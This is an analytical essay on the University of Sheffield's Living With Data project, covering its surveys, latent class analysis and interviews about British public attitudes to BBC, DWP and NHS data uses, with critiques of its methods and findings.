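# Living With Data: Helen Kennedy's study of what the British public thinks about uses of personal data

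## What the project asked and which data uses it studied

Living With Data, a research project at the University of Sheffield, asked what people in the UK know, think and feel about how organisations collect, analyse and share data about them. The team called these processes "data uses" because the phrase was short and easy to use in conversation (Fratczak, 2022, *Living With Data research*). Helen Kennedy, a professor in the university's Department of Sociological Studies, led the work. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that supports research on education, welfare and justice, funded it under grant OSP/43959. The project's full title in the grant announcement (University of Sheffield, *Living with data*) ended with the question of what would make data practices "fair", so from the start the team wanted people's views on how data should be used as well as how it is used.

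Kennedy started the project with Jo Bates of the university's Information School, Mark Taylor of the Sheffield Methods Institute and research fellow Susan Oman. The Nuffield Foundation, which funded the project, also lists Itzelle Medina-Perea, Lulu Pinney, Hannah Ditchfield and Monika Fratczak on its project page, *Living with data*. The project studied data uses at the BBC, which is the national broadcaster, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, and the National Health Service (NHS). Only the BBC and DWP were partners in the project. The team surveyed 2,000 people in each of two waves and held interviews and focus groups with 112 people.

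The main outputs, in order:

- 2020: Kennedy, Oman and colleagues, in *Public understanding and perceptions of data practices*, reviewed earlier research.
- After the survey wave of late 2020: the team reported its first results, which the university announced in the University of Sheffield's *New survey finds high level of public concern over use of their personal data*.
- 2022: the final report appeared, and the University of Sheffield summarised it in an announcement about public opposition to data uses that cause harm or make money for companies. In August Kennedy, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Living With Data*, released the survey data. In November came a short article on the interviews by Oman, Ditchfield and Kennedy (2022), in *To understand uses of personal data in the present people draw on the past and imagine the future*.
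- November 2023: Taylor, Kennedy and Oman (2023), in *Challenging assumptions about the relationship between awareness of and attitudes to data uses*, analysed the first survey wave.
- 2023, with journal publication in 2024: Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, drew lessons from the team's attempts to describe data uses to the public.
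- 2024: two articles used the interviews and focus groups. Kennedy, Ditchfield and Oman (2024), in *How people connect fairness and equity when they talk about data uses*, took up fairness, and Ditchfield, Oman and colleagues (2024), in *What ifs*, took up imagination.

### The idea behind the project

Kennedy (2018), *Living with Data*, an essay in the philosophy journal *Krisis*, had already argued for research of this kind. It is about "datafication", the quantifying of parts of life that people used to experience without numbers, such as friendships, fitness or getting around town. Scholars had written a great deal about the harms of datafication, including surveillance, the loss of privacy and discrimination by algorithm, but they had mostly studied the powerful organisations responsible. Even those who looked at attempts to open data up, through hackathons or the self-tracking enthusiasts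 of the Quantified Self movement, ended up studying people with unusual technical skill, and hardly anyone had asked the rest of the public about datafication.

Kennedy saw two problems with this. Activists who wanted fairer arrangements had to rely on experts to judge what was fair. And the research described a world in which data oppresses people who can do little about it, which is a poor starting point for anyone hoping to change things. She counted only a handful of exceptions worldwide, including work on health data and the Our Data Bodies project on discrimination.

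She proposed two ways to fill the gap. One was phenomenology, which here means studying datafication from the point of view of the people living through it, including how they reflect on what they do. The other was Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which judges social arrangements by what they enable people to do and be. For data, the relevant capabilities might include controlling one's own data, opting in or out of its collection, and making sense of what happens to it. Data activists talked about all of these, but it was an open question whether ordinary people thought they would improve their lives.

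The essay offers little evidence on this point, as Kennedy partly acknowledged. She drew on her research in councils, museums and social media analytics firms, where staff and clients wanted numbers to report upwards and some of them knew the numbers were poor. She also used a study of how people respond to charts, in which some participants said the charts made them feel stupid. These examples make a reasonable case that feelings shape how people deal with data, but they come from workplaces and encounters with graphics, so they can't establish what people think about an organisation holding their records. The essay is best read as an argument for collecting that evidence.

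Kennedy had also worked with Rhianne Jones, a BBC researcher, on an earlier UK survey about what good data management would look like. *Public perceptions of good data management* (Hartman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) reports that survey.

### What earlier research had found

The project's 2020 review covered studies of public views on "data practices", its term then for the systematic collection, analysis and sharing of data and the results of doing so. The team searched academic databases systematically and also searched by hand, starting with work it already knew and following leads from it. According to the University of Sheffield, it concentrated on around 100 empirical studies from the previous five years, out of hundreds of references. It left out research on children's understanding because that is a separate specialism, and research on health because good syntheses already existed.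 Academic studies could come from any country, but "grey literature" (reports by charities, companies, think tanks and government) had to concern the UK.

These choices skew the review's evidence. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, who heard the team present its work in June 2022, noted in *Data Power Conference 2022* (Davies, 2022) that most of the qualitative research came from academic publications and most of the surveys from the grey literature. The review's survey figures therefore probably come disproportionately from Britain and from bodies with a stake in policy, while its more detailed accounts of how people think could come from anywhere. Because the review excluded health, it also offers little baseline for the two NHS data uses the project later studied.

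Some people understand some data practices, and people with a similar understanding can draw different conclusions from it. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Doteveryone, a think tank, in which about 70% of respondents knew that companies collect data on their online purchases, but only 17% knew that companies also collect what other people share about them. Surveys of how well people know their legal rights over data seem to conflict. The UK regulator found understanding relatively low, while the European Commission found it high compared with other European countries. Both could be right, since understanding may be low in the UK but still higher than in other European countries.

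The most consistent finding was concern, and Kennedy and colleagues reported extensive evidence of it across all the literature. But many people saw both benefits and harms in the same practice, and some felt reasonably in control of data they could easily access, such as their own fitness records. Emotions mattered too, and the review treated them as closely connected to reasoning, so policy-makers who dismiss worry as irrational misunderstand it. Trust varied by sector and was higher for health than for social media. People could also trust an institution without trusting everything it did. For instance, they trusted the police with their data but distrusted automated decisions in criminal justice. The review added that distrust is sometimes appropriate, because organisations have to earn trust.

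The review discussed "digital resignation", a term from the American scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, as one reason why people who say they are worried about their data carry on using the services. On this account, people dislike what happens to their data but feel unable to control it, so they keep using a service without really accepting its terms. Draper and Turow also hold companies partly responsible. As Bates and colleagues summarise the argument, firms encourage the sense of futility through jargon, diversion and misleading names. If people are resigned in this way, their continued use of a service doesn't show that they consent to its terms. But it doesn't show that they are resigned either, because they may not much mind, whatever they tell researchers. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask people whether they feel they have a choice. The review attributed the resignation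 reading to "some researchers" and pointed out that other people actively resist.

Most of the studies found that people were dissatisfied and wanted change. They associated fairer practice with honesty and real dialogue, enforceable rules with a right to redress, and personal control. Researchers disagreed more about who should act. Those who study systems tended to look to technology companies and better design, while critical scholars looked to governments. Some of the proposals were already law under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the review left open whether people wanted better enforcement of existing rules or fairer rules. It concluded more firmly that inequality plays a major role in how people experience data practices and therefore in what they think of them, though it also called for more research on the differences between groups.

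The review's last finding was that a study's results depend partly on its method, the wording of its questions, and the researchers' discipline and even their politics. It advised policy-makers to look past headline results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body founded by the Nuffield Foundation, later quoted this advice when it reviewed nearly 40 studies. The same caution applies equally to the Sheffield team. In the University of Sheffield's announcement, Kennedy used the review to argue that the contact-tracing app then planned for the pandemic should stay optional. That may well have been sound advice, but it applied general findings to health, the one domain the review had deliberately left out.

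### Six data uses, and who picked them

Earlier surveys had often asked about data in the abstract. The Sheffield team wanted reactions to particular systems, and to everyday public ones, since famous commercial cases had already had plenty of attention. It settled on six:

- BBC Box was a prototype device that brought together data about what a person watches and listens to. The user controlled who could draw on it to make recommendations.
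- BBC Own It was a free app to support children while they chatted and explored online, without adult supervision. An algorithm assessed what a child typed, the feelings they reported and their quiz answers, and then sent alerts or suggestions.
- DWP Confirm Your Identity let people claiming Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, prove online who they were. It matched data across the DWP, the tax authority and private organisations, including financial ones.
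- DWP Dynamic Trust Hub explored extra security checks behind the scenes at log-in, such as the time of day, the device and the rhythm of a person's typing.
- The NHS Covid-19 Data Store held data in one national store for the organisations coordinating the response to the pandemic. Amazon and Palantir, an American data company, were involved.
- An NHS research project on antibiotic prescribing matched data from different datasets and relied on data that one organisation had passed to another.

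Staff at the BBC and the DWP chose the four systems studied at their organisations. Bates and colleagues had asked for systems that used data about users, aimed to improve those users' experience, involved some algorithmic processing and might affect different groups differently. They knew too little about what systems existed to ask for specific ones. They had hoped for some major systems but mostly got small ones that were still in development. The DWP told them that it did very little algorithmic processing, and the only example in its two systems was a possible future check at log-in. Bates and colleagues suspect that caution about reputation and security influenced the choices, but they also describe staff who were keen to show responsible work. For the NHS cases, the team pieced together an account of the Covid store from public documents and took the antibiotic project from Medina-Perea's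 earlier research.

All this limits what the findings can cover. For example, none of the six systems decided who was entitled to a benefit, so we can infer little from a favourable response to the DWP's identity checks about how people would view a system that did. Criticism of a fairly safe system may be better evidence that people would object at least as much to a riskier one, but I'd put only moderate weight on it, because the researchers told participants about one alleged harm and one alleged benefit for every system, however likely each was.

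The difference in selection also makes it harder to compare the organisations. If people judged the Covid store more harshly than BBC Box, they might have been reacting to the NHS or to the companies involved, or the difference might have arisen because the researchers chose the Covid store and the BBC chose BBC Box.

Survey respondents read a written account of each data use and answered questions about it. In interviews and focus groups, participants looked at diagrams of how data moved through a system while a researcher talked them through the details. Contacts at the BBC and the DWP checked the accounts of their own systems. Ditchfield and colleagues point out that few participants are likely to have known the systems beforehand. Much of what the project recorded is therefore people's response to a description, which differs from the lived experience Kennedy called for in 2018, although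 participants could and did draw on their own lives in the discussion.

For the interviews and focus groups the team sorted the six data uses into four overlapping themes, which the project's data record, Living With Data, sets out:

| Theme | What it means | Data uses |
|---|---|---|
| Data matching | Combining or comparing data from different datasets | Antibiotic project, Confirm Your Identity |
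| Data ownership and control | Who owns and controls data about a person | BBC Box, BBC Own It, Covid-19 Data Store |
| Data sharing and re-use | One organisation passing data it has collected to another | Antibiotic project, Covid-19 Data Store, BBC Own It |
| Algorithmic processing | Machines making decisions, predictions or recommendations | BBC Box, BBC Own It, Dynamic Trust Hub |

No theme includes examples from all three organisations. Algorithmic processing has none from the NHS, and data sharing has none from the DWP. Each participant also saw only two or three of the visualisations. A participant who disliked algorithmic processing had therefore seen only how the BBC or the DWP used it, and might have felt differently about its use in a hospital.

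## What the surveys found about concern, trust and awareness

The first survey wave ran in September and October 2020, during the pandemic. Qualtrics, a web survey platform, recruited the respondents and hosted the questionnaire. Taylor and colleagues aimed for a sample that matched UK adults on gender, age, income and disability. They then recruited extra people from groups that would otherwise have been too small to analyse: people born outside the UK; LGBTQ+ people; Black, Asian and other racialised people; and people receiving Universal Credit.

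People who take online surveys for money sometimes rush or type nonsense, so the team removed anyone who wrote gibberish or irrelevant text when asked for further thoughts. It also removed anyone who finished in under 450 seconds, which was half the median time in a pilot of 40 people. That left 2,000 respondents.

The sample was still slightly better qualified than the country, because people who opt into web surveys tend to have more qualifications and the team did not recruit extra people with few. The web survey also missed people who are offline, who have particular reason to worry about public services that depend on data. Because of the extra recruitment, 20% of respondents were LGBTQ+, far above the national share, and Taylor and colleagues do not mention weighting the answers to correct for this. The imbalance probably made little difference to the overall figures on attitudes, which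 barely varied by sexuality.

Oman and colleagues mention a second wave of the same size, also about public sector data uses, but don't give its date. It had probably finished by August 2022, when the team released *Living with Data*, a dataset with the plural "surveys" in its title. Taylor and colleagues analysed only the first wave, and Ditchfield and colleagues, writing in 2024, refer to a single survey of 2,000 people. The percentages below come from the first wave, except those from the University of Sheffield's 2022 announcement of the final report, which gives survey results without specifying the wave. None of these publications compares the two waves, so we can't tell from them whether opinion changed.

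### What worried people

Respondents rated their agreement with ten statements about data uses. Most wanted to know who has access to data about them (83%) and where organisations store it (80%), and most wanted more control over how organisations use it (83%). More than half (60%) disagreed with a statement supporting corporate profit-making from personal data. Only 26% said they had no strong opinions about the collection and use of their data.

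Taylor and colleagues interpret these answers, taken together, as a sign of high concern. The 60% is better evidence for that than either 83%, because people can want to know who holds their data without being worried about it, and agreeing takes no effort. The order of the questions may also have raised concern. Before the ten statements, respondents answered true-or-false questions about how organisations collect and use data, and the team then showed them the correct answers. Respondents had therefore just read a list of ways in which organisations track people. Taylor and colleagues report this step but don't discuss how it might have affected the responses.

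Just over half of respondents (52%) agreed that collecting and analysing data can be good for society, but only 12% agreed strongly. Another 34% neither agreed nor disagreed, a larger share than for any other statement. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the lack of strong agreement may indicate hesitation. It could also mean that people found the statement too general to judge, since whether data does any good depends on who uses it and for what.

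According to the University of Sheffield's *Public concern about data use remains high, according to survey*, people in the first wave were highly concerned about certain data uses, even compared with everyday concerns such as migration or local crime. They worried most about unfair uses and about companies profiting from data originally collected for health or social purposes. They worried little about the use of personal data to manage Covid-19, but much more about organisations tracking when, where and how they log on. The DWP's Dynamic Trust Hub explored a similar kind of tracking.

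This order is slightly surprising, since people usually consider health records more sensitive than log-in times. The purpose of a data use seems to have mattered more to people than the type of data, at least in the autumn of 2020, when the purpose was urgent and familiar. But the result doesn't mean that people approved of everything done with pandemic data, since they can accept the use of health data against a virus and still object to the companies handling it. In 2022 the University of Sheffield singled out the involvement of Amazon and Palantir in the NHS Covid-19 Data Store as a particular concern.

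The 2022 announcement's figure of "only 5 per cent" support for commercial companies profiting from personal data is hard to reconcile with the first wave. Taylor and colleagues found that 17% of first-wave respondents agreed with nearly every statement, apparently including the one in favour of corporate profit, so total support in that wave was probably well above 5%. The 5% may count only those who strongly agreed, or it may come from the second wave or a differently worded question. The 60% figure for opposition is safer to quote, since its wave and wording are known.

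### Trust in particular organisations

The University of Sheffield reported four differences between groups in 2022:

- Black, Asian and other racially minoritised people had less trust in how the police use data than White people had.
- Older people trusted their GP more than younger people did.
- LGBTQ+ people trusted health organisations less than heterosexual cisgender people did.
- Disabled people were more positive about the sharing of health data than people without a disability.

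The announcement gives no percentages for these findings, so they show which way opinion leans but not by how much. They fit with another result from the first wave. The University of Sheffield reported that some distrust comes from people's general attitudes to an organisation or sector, whatever it does with data. If so, a police force that improves its data systems may gain little trust from people who distrust it for other reasons.

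People's general attitudes to data uses are a poor guide to their trust in a particular organisation. Older respondents trusted their GPs more but were also more critical of data uses overall. LGBTQ+ respondents trusted health organisations less, but their general attitudes hardly differed from other respondents'. A single national figure for "trust in data use" would not show either pattern.

### Sorting respondents into classes

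The team also wanted to know whether people who are more aware of data uses view them more favourably. It measured awareness with 19 statements, 13 true and 6 false, which respondents marked as true, false or don't know. Most people recognised the common practices. For example, 91% said that organisations collect data by tracking what people do online. Respondents did worse on the false statements, and 56% wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy will not share their data without permission.

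Many of the statements came from the 2018 Doteveryone survey, but the Sheffield team added the word "any", asking whether "any organizations" did these things. In the Sheffield survey, 83% said that organisations collect data that people have shared collectively, compared with 57% in the earlier survey. The added word probably contributed to the increase, as Taylor and colleagues suggest, and two more years of news about data may have contributed too.

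One of the six false statements, that organisations track people's eye movements to see what they look at online, may be true. 48% of respondents believed it. Some of the team also doubted that it was false, because companies have at least tried this, but the team followed Doteveryone in counting it as false. Taylor and colleagues argue that people who answered "true" may have been reluctant to rule it out. It was one of 19 statements, so it is unlikely to have affected the results much.

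To find patterns in the answers, the team used latent class analysis. The method assumes that the population contains several hidden groups, or classes, and that people in the same class have the same probability of giving each answer. Within a class, a person's answer to one question tells us nothing more about their answer to another. The probability of a whole set of answers is then

P(answers) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ pₖⱼ

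where πₖ is the share of people in class k, and pₖⱼ is the probability that someone in that class gives the observed answer to question j. The analysis works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a number of classes.
2. The software starts with a guess at the size of each class and its answer probabilities.
3. It uses these to calculate how likely each respondent is to belong to each class.
4. It re-estimates the sizes and probabilities from the result, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the fit stops improving.
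5. Each respondent goes into their most probable class.

As an invented example, suppose there are two classes of equal size. People in the first accept any given false statement 80% of the time, and those in the second 20% of the time. The probability that a respondent is in the first class and accepts two false statements is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. For the second class, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. A respondent who accepts both statements therefore has a 0.32/0.34, or 94%, chance of belonging to the first class.

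The team did this twice, once for awareness and once for the ten attitude statements. Each time it tried two to ten classes and ran each model ten times, a standard precaution against poor solutions caused by bad starting guesses. It chose four classes both times.

Respondents fell into four classes by awareness. The Aware (25%) mostly answered correctly, Believers (38%) tended to say that statements were true, Disbelievers (14%) tended to say that they were false, and Don't knows (23%) mostly said they didn't know. Respondents also fell into four classes by attitude. The Critical (36%) strongly wanted more control and information and strongly opposed corporate profit. The Cautious (34%) leaned the same way but less strongly, the Neutral (13%) mostly neither agreed nor disagreed, and the Agree class (17%) agreed with almost everything.

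The statistics didn't clearly favour any number of classes. Taylor and colleagues chose four because the results were easy to interpret and the classes were large enough to compare. They argue that the division by strength of feeling is not an artefact of their choices, because the method builds classes from the data without defining them beforehand. That is only partly right, because the team set the number of classes, and the percentages would have been different with three or six.

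The Agree class is also hard to interpret. Its members said they had no strong opinions about data, but also that they were concerned about commercial companies in public services. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this could be digital resignation, or that some of these people may have found the statements confusing or ticked the same box for every statement to finish quickly. Careless answering can't explain the demand for information, though. Even without the Agree class, at least 79% of the remaining respondents wanted to know who has access to their data.

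### Are better-informed people more critical?

When Taylor and colleagues compared the two sets of classes, their central finding was that 46% of the Aware were Critical, compared with 37% of Believers, 34% of Don't knows and 20% of Disbelievers. The table gives the full breakdown. The Cautious figures for the Aware and the Disbelievers are what remains after subtracting the other three classes, and some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

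| Awareness class | Critical | Cautious | Neutral | Agree | Critical plus Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 46% | 31% | 9% | 14% | 77% |
| Believers | 37% | 33% | 9% | 22% | 70% |
| Disbelievers | 20% | 34% | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Don't knows | 34% | 41% | 19% | 7% | 75% |
| All respondents | 36% | 34% | 13% | 17% | 70% |

The sample contained about 500 Aware respondents, of whom 230 were Critical and 155 were Cautious. Of about 460 Don't knows, 156 were Critical and 189 were Cautious. The Critical share was 12 percentage points higher among the Aware, a gap too large to put down to chance in groups of this size. But the Critical and the Cautious hold similar opinions and differ mainly in how strongly they hold them. Together they make up 77% of the Aware and 75% of the Don't knows, which is no real difference. The Aware are therefore about as likely as the Don't knows to have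 misgivings about data uses, but they feel them more strongly.

Taylor and colleagues found that 31% of the Aware are Cautious, compared with 34% of the whole sample. This implies that the Aware are less likely to be Cautious, but Taylor and colleagues write in their discussion that the Aware are moderately more likely to be.

Only 54% of the Disbelievers are either Critical or Cautious. Taylor and colleagues call them the least aware group, and they do deny many things that organisations really do. That would help explain their milder attitudes, since people have less reason to object to a practice they think doesn't happen. The Believers fit the argument less well. Someone who marked every statement as true would get 13 out of 19 right, including every real data use on the list. If awareness means knowing that data uses happen, Believers have plenty of it, yet they are only about as critical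 as the average respondent. The Aware differ from them mainly in being able to spot false statements.

Careless answering might also exaggerate the result. Someone who ticks the same box throughout will be classed as a Believer, a Disbeliever or a Don't know, but can't be classed as Aware, because that requires telling true statements from false ones. On the attitude questions, the same person will probably be classed as Agree or Neutral. This would make the less aware classes look less critical than they are. If everyone in Agree and Neutral is excluded as a rough check, the Critical make up 60% of the remaining Aware, 53% of Believers, 45% of Don't knows and 37% of Disbelievers. The order stays the same, so careless answering is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

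A difference in confidence is harder to rule out. People who are comfortable marking a statement true or false may also be more comfortable choosing "strongly agree", while people who say "don't know" may prefer milder answers to everything. That would produce much of the gap between the Aware and the Don't knows even if awareness didn't affect opinions.

### Differences between groups

Age, gender and education don't seem to explain why the Aware are more critical. They could do so only if the groups that were more often Aware were also more often Critical. Men were more often Aware than women (28% against 23%) but less often Critical (33% against 39%). Graduates were more often Aware than people with no qualifications (29% against 17%) but about as often Critical. Older people were much more often Critical, but the share of Aware respondents was between 24% and 27% in every age group.

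Age alone does not seem to explain why only 20% of Disbelievers were Critical. Young people were more likely to be Disbelievers, at 26% of those aged 18 to 24 compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. The youngest group was also the least Critical, at 27%, against 44% of people aged 55 to 64. But the published figures imply that if only age mattered, about 34% of Disbelievers would be Critical. Taylor and colleagues reverse the age pattern in their discussion, where they say that younger people were more likely to be Believers and older people Disbelievers. Their results section and table both show the opposite.

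Ethnic differences were larger for awareness than for criticism. Only 16% of Asian and 19% of Black respondents were Aware, against 26% of White British respondents, while the Critical share was between 35% and 41% in every ethnic group. Taylor and colleagues write that Black people were more often Neutral, but in their table Black respondents were slightly less often Neutral than White British ones (11% against 14%) and twice as often in the Agree class (31% against 15%). This is weak evidence that Black respondents were content with data uses, because they made up only about 6% of the sample, roughly 120 people, and the Agree class is the hardest to interpret. Contentment would also be hard to reconcile with their lower trust in the police's data uses.

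Taylor and colleagues conclude that people outside disadvantaged groups also worry about how data uses might harm those groups. The class figures only partly support this. They show that concern is common across the population, but not whom people are concerned about, because someone can be Critical purely out of concern for themselves.

### The case against the deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that people distrust something because they know too little about it, and that they will approve of it once they know more. Taylor and colleagues see this assumption behind two popular responses to public distrust of data uses. Transparency gives people better information about data systems, and data literacy gives them better skills for making sense of it. They say both responses are based on the idea that a lack of understanding causes the "data trust deficit", a phrase the Royal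 Statistical Society used in 2014.

Taylor and colleagues argue that if ignorance caused distrust, the people who know most would be the most favourable, but in the survey they were the most critical. Attitudes must therefore depend on the data uses themselves and whether they deserve trust. Taylor and colleagues draw here on older criticism of the deficit model in research on public attitudes to science, and on the American sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who studied Black people's engagement with health projects and used the term "informed refusal" for cases where people receive the information and still say no. Taylor and colleagues conclude that organisations have to improve what they do with data if they want attitudes to improve. They don't conclude that organisations should tell people less, since their respondents clearly wanted to know more.

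The survey is good evidence against the simplest version of the deficit model, in which more awareness reliably goes with more approval. But it doesn't show that informing people makes them more critical, because it measured awareness and attitudes at the same time. People who already distrust companies may read more about what companies do with data. To test whether information changes attitudes, researchers would need to give it to some people chosen at random and compare them with others who didn't get it.

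The team showed respondents the correct answers before they rated the ten statements, which came close to being an accidental test of whether information changes attitudes. The Disbelievers had been told about the practices they had just denied, and they were still the least critical class. A few corrected facts evidently didn't make them as critical as the Aware, so awareness of those facts can't be the only difference between the two classes. But the survey had neither a group that never saw the answers nor a measure of attitudes beforehand, so there is no way to tell whether the corrections changed anyone's mind, or whether people read them.

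A defender of transparency could also object that the survey tested the wrong kind of knowledge. Taylor and colleagues say they measured awareness, a general consciousness that data uses happen, and not a full understanding of the details. A person can know that organisations collect data from smart devices without knowing who can see it, what the law forbids or what happens when someone breaks the rules. Learning those details might reassure people, at least where the safeguards are good.

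## What people said in interviews and focus groups

In the interviews and focus groups, a researcher took participants through the details of two or three data uses and asked what they thought. Ditchfield and colleagues analysed these conversations in *What ifs* and found that people who had clear information still imagined errors, misuse and hostile governments.

### Who took part and how the sessions ran

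The team spoke to 112 people, by video call or phone because of the pandemic. It wanted to know how inequality affects people's views, so it recruited a diverse group, in which 85% of participants belonged to at least one disadvantaged group and 46% to two or more.

These figures are less striking than they look, because the team counted women as a disadvantaged group. If we count the women, disabled people, LGBTQ+ people and ethnic minorities in the first survey wave, and assume that these characteristics are independent, about 78% of survey respondents would belong to at least one of these groups and about 35% to two or more. The interview sample was probably more disadvantaged than the survey sample, but not by much.

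Recruiting for diversity is a sensible way to find out what kinds of concern exist, including some that a small random sample would miss, but it can't show how common any concern is in the country. Ditchfield and colleagues also don't report how many of the 112 participants imagined things in the ways the paper describes.

The sessions moved from general questions to particular systems:

1. Researchers asked what participants knew about uses of personal data, what benefits and concerns they saw, and whether they had acted on any concerns.
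2. They showed the visualisations, asked participants to describe what they saw, and added details where needed.
3. They asked broad questions, such as "What do you think of this data use?", and let participants lead the discussion.

The team then sorted the transcripts into themes, some drawn from its research questions and others found in the conversations. Several coders discussed the same transcripts to check that they were applying the labels consistently.

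Ditchfield and colleagues acknowledge that the information may have led people to think about data uses in ways they otherwise wouldn't have. To keep the accounts balanced, the team consulted its partners and outside experts, such as civil society groups that campaign on data. But the researchers had asked about concerns at the start and mentioned an alleged harm for every system, so people were likely to voice worries. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what people worry about, and why, than of how much they worry.

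But learning about a data use doesn't always make people warier. In Smart Data Research UK's *SDR UK Public Dialogue report 2025* (2025), members of the public knew little about "smart data" research at first but grew more enthusiastic as they learned more.

### Imagining misuse, error and political change

Ditchfield and colleagues use "imagining" to mean building a mental image of something that isn't present. They distinguish this from "imaginaries", a more common term in research on technology for pictures of the world that a whole society or government shares. They wanted to know what individuals do when making up their minds.

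Some participants imagined data uses turning out differently from the researcher's description. All four examples in the article concern BBC Own It, the app that assesses what children type and sends them alerts.

Louisa, a charity worker with a daughter, heard that the BBC might share anonymous, combined data from the app with university researchers to help evaluate it. She asked what would happen if someone used the research for "the very opposite" of its purpose, to target particular children. She accepted that the data wouldn't identify her daughter, but said it might reveal that nine-year-old girls like horses and certain American shows, which someone could use to single out that group. She said she was only playing devil's advocate. Her point is a good one, because someone who knows what nine-year-old girls tend to like can try to influence them without knowing any of their names.

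Ellis, a nonbinary and bisexual data analyst, was concerned about who decides what counts as risky behaviour. They cited a news story about a UK counter-terrorism list that included Greenpeace alongside neo-Nazi groups. By that definition, a child who looked up Greenpeace out of interest in climate change might seem interested in terrorism. Ellis also imagined political pressure on the BBC to flag LGBTQ+ content, though they thought this was probably a while off in the UK. All of this could happen without the app malfunctioning if the BBC changed its definition of a problem.

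Oman, Ditchfield and Kennedy describe a similar fear about the 2021 Census, the first to ask about sexual orientation and gender identity. Matthew, a gay man, understood that the answers could help the government plan services. But he could also imagine a future right-wing administration using them to find and arrest him. He called this a "dystopian fantasy" but pointed out that such things have happened before.

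The other two scenarios were more ordinary. Jill imagined the algorithm mistakenly sending an alert about bullying to a happy child, who then panics. Lewis thought the app sounded great, but he imagined someone hijacking its record of a child's keystrokes and wanted to know quite a bit more before making up his mind.

People worry easily about children, so Own It may have been unusually likely to prompt scenarios like these. The article has no examples from BBC Box or the two NHS data uses, so it's unclear whether people would imagine misuse as readily for an adult's viewing history or prescriptions.

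### Imagining other people's difficulties

Participants also imagined how someone in a different social position would cope with a system, and sometimes compared that person with themselves. Ditchfield and colleagues call this "locating the self and others". Participants did this most often when discussing the two DWP systems, probably because people in hardship depend on the department.

Tahira, a charity worker with a household income of at least £50,000, discussed the Dynamic Trust Hub, which explored background checks on details such as log-in time. She said that 5% of her saw the need for extra security, while 95% thought it would make the process more bureaucratic and "more exclusive". Her example was someone with three jobs who logs in between shifts, at irregular times, and has to get through another layer of security when those times don't match the usual pattern. She said she knew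 many people who worked like this. Her worry is also the easiest to test, since the DWP could compare how often shift workers and other claimants would face extra checks.

Huso, a teacher, talked about people in her community who rely on library computers. The screens face the room, so anyone can see what they are doing, and she asked who would want to fill out security checks there. She said the Trust Hub, a welfare log-in, was probably the worst of the three data uses she had seen. The other two were BBC Box and BBC Own It, which nobody has to use. She might not have ranked the Trust Hub last if she had also compared it with the NHS Covid-19 Data Store.

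Kerry and Rosie were responding to Confirm Your Identity, which relies partly on Government Gateway, a log-in system for government services. Both had struggled with the Gateway. Kerry, a public sector consultant, said that she and her partner had "about seven degrees" between them and had still spent a frustrating evening on it. She said it filled her with rage to imagine a stressed single mother who needs money to feed her children having to use it. Rosie, a physiotherapist, had found the process slow despite having a degree, and dreaded to think how someone without English as a first language would manage.

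Both women reasoned that a system they found hard would be harder for someone with fewer advantages. That is plausible, but their experience was with the Gateway, and few participants are likely to have known the DWP's own systems. Ditchfield and colleagues also concede that Kerry's picture of a single mother draws on a common image that doesn't fit all single mothers.

At a conference panel in 2022, as Davies noted, the team reported that survey respondents receiving Universal Credit were more likely than others to trust the DWP's data practices. Claimants may find these systems less troubling than outsiders imagine. But people can trust the department with their data and still find it hard to log in. The web survey also missed people with no internet access, whom Huso worried about, and anyone who gave up at the identity check may never have become a claimant. The article doesn't identify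 anyone it quotes on the DWP systems as a claimant, so it can't show whether claimants are less troubled by them.

### Whether people imagine because they lack information

Earlier researchers often explained imagining as a substitute for knowledge. Taina Bucher, for example, studied Facebook users who didn't know how the site's algorithm worked and built elaborate theories about it. Ditchfield and colleagues reject this explanation for their own participants, who had information about each data use and imagined things anyway. They think people used the information as a starting point for imagining. Better explanations won't necessarily stop people imagining, and shouldn't, because imagining helps people question a data use instead of accepting it.

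One problem with this argument is that participants had some information but may not have believed they had all of it. Three of the same researchers suggested this in 2022, when Oman and colleagues wrote that participants imagined things "to fill in assumed gaps", possibly because past misuse and secrecy had led them to assume that the team's accounts left something out. They added that nobody had yet tested this explanation. The University of Sheffield's *New survey finds high level of public concern* had also reported that people "often imagine the worst" when they lack information.

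According to Davies, some visualisations had blurred sections because even a research team couldn't always find out what happened to data between its collection and its final use. Participants who suspected there was more to a system could therefore have been right.

The second problem is that every participant received information. Without a similar group that received none, we can't tell whether the information made people imagine less, more, or just different things.

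I think the disagreement is partly about what counts as a gap in knowledge. Lewis wanted to know more about Own It, and a good account of its security might have reassured him. No description of the app could have reassured Ellis, because nobody knows what a future government will want. Strict legal limits on the use of the data might have helped him more. Tahira used something she knew about shift work, which the visualisation didn't cover, to predict a problem with the Trust Hub. She wasn't missing a fact about it, so her case is the best evidence that imagining can do more than fill in for missing knowledge. Lewis's case suggests that missing information still matters, and Ditchfield and colleagues accept that people sometimes imagine what they don't know.

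### Fairness and equity

Jill said that Own It could be "unfair" if its algorithm was poor, while Tahira objected that the Trust Hub would exclude people. Many scholars would say Jill's complaint is about fairness and Tahira's is about equity, which means taking account of people's unequal starting positions. In their 2024 article on fairness, Kennedy and colleagues question how far ordinary people distinguish fairness from equity.

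The researchers were responding to two academic criticisms of fairness as a remedy for the harms of data. One is that talk of fairness ignores the power relationships that produce the harms. The other is that fairness is a "floating signifier", a word with no specific meaning of its own.

In their book *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein argue that data scientists should focus on equity instead of fairness, as a review in *American Scientist* explains. A table from a draft of the book, which appears in Data Smart Schools' *Data feminism introductory thoughts* (2019), puts fairness among the concepts that locate a problem in individuals or technical systems, and equity among those that recognise structural differences in power and try to dismantle them. The book's definition of equity, given in the University of Notre Dame's *Challenge Power*, contrasts treating people equitably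 with treating them equally.

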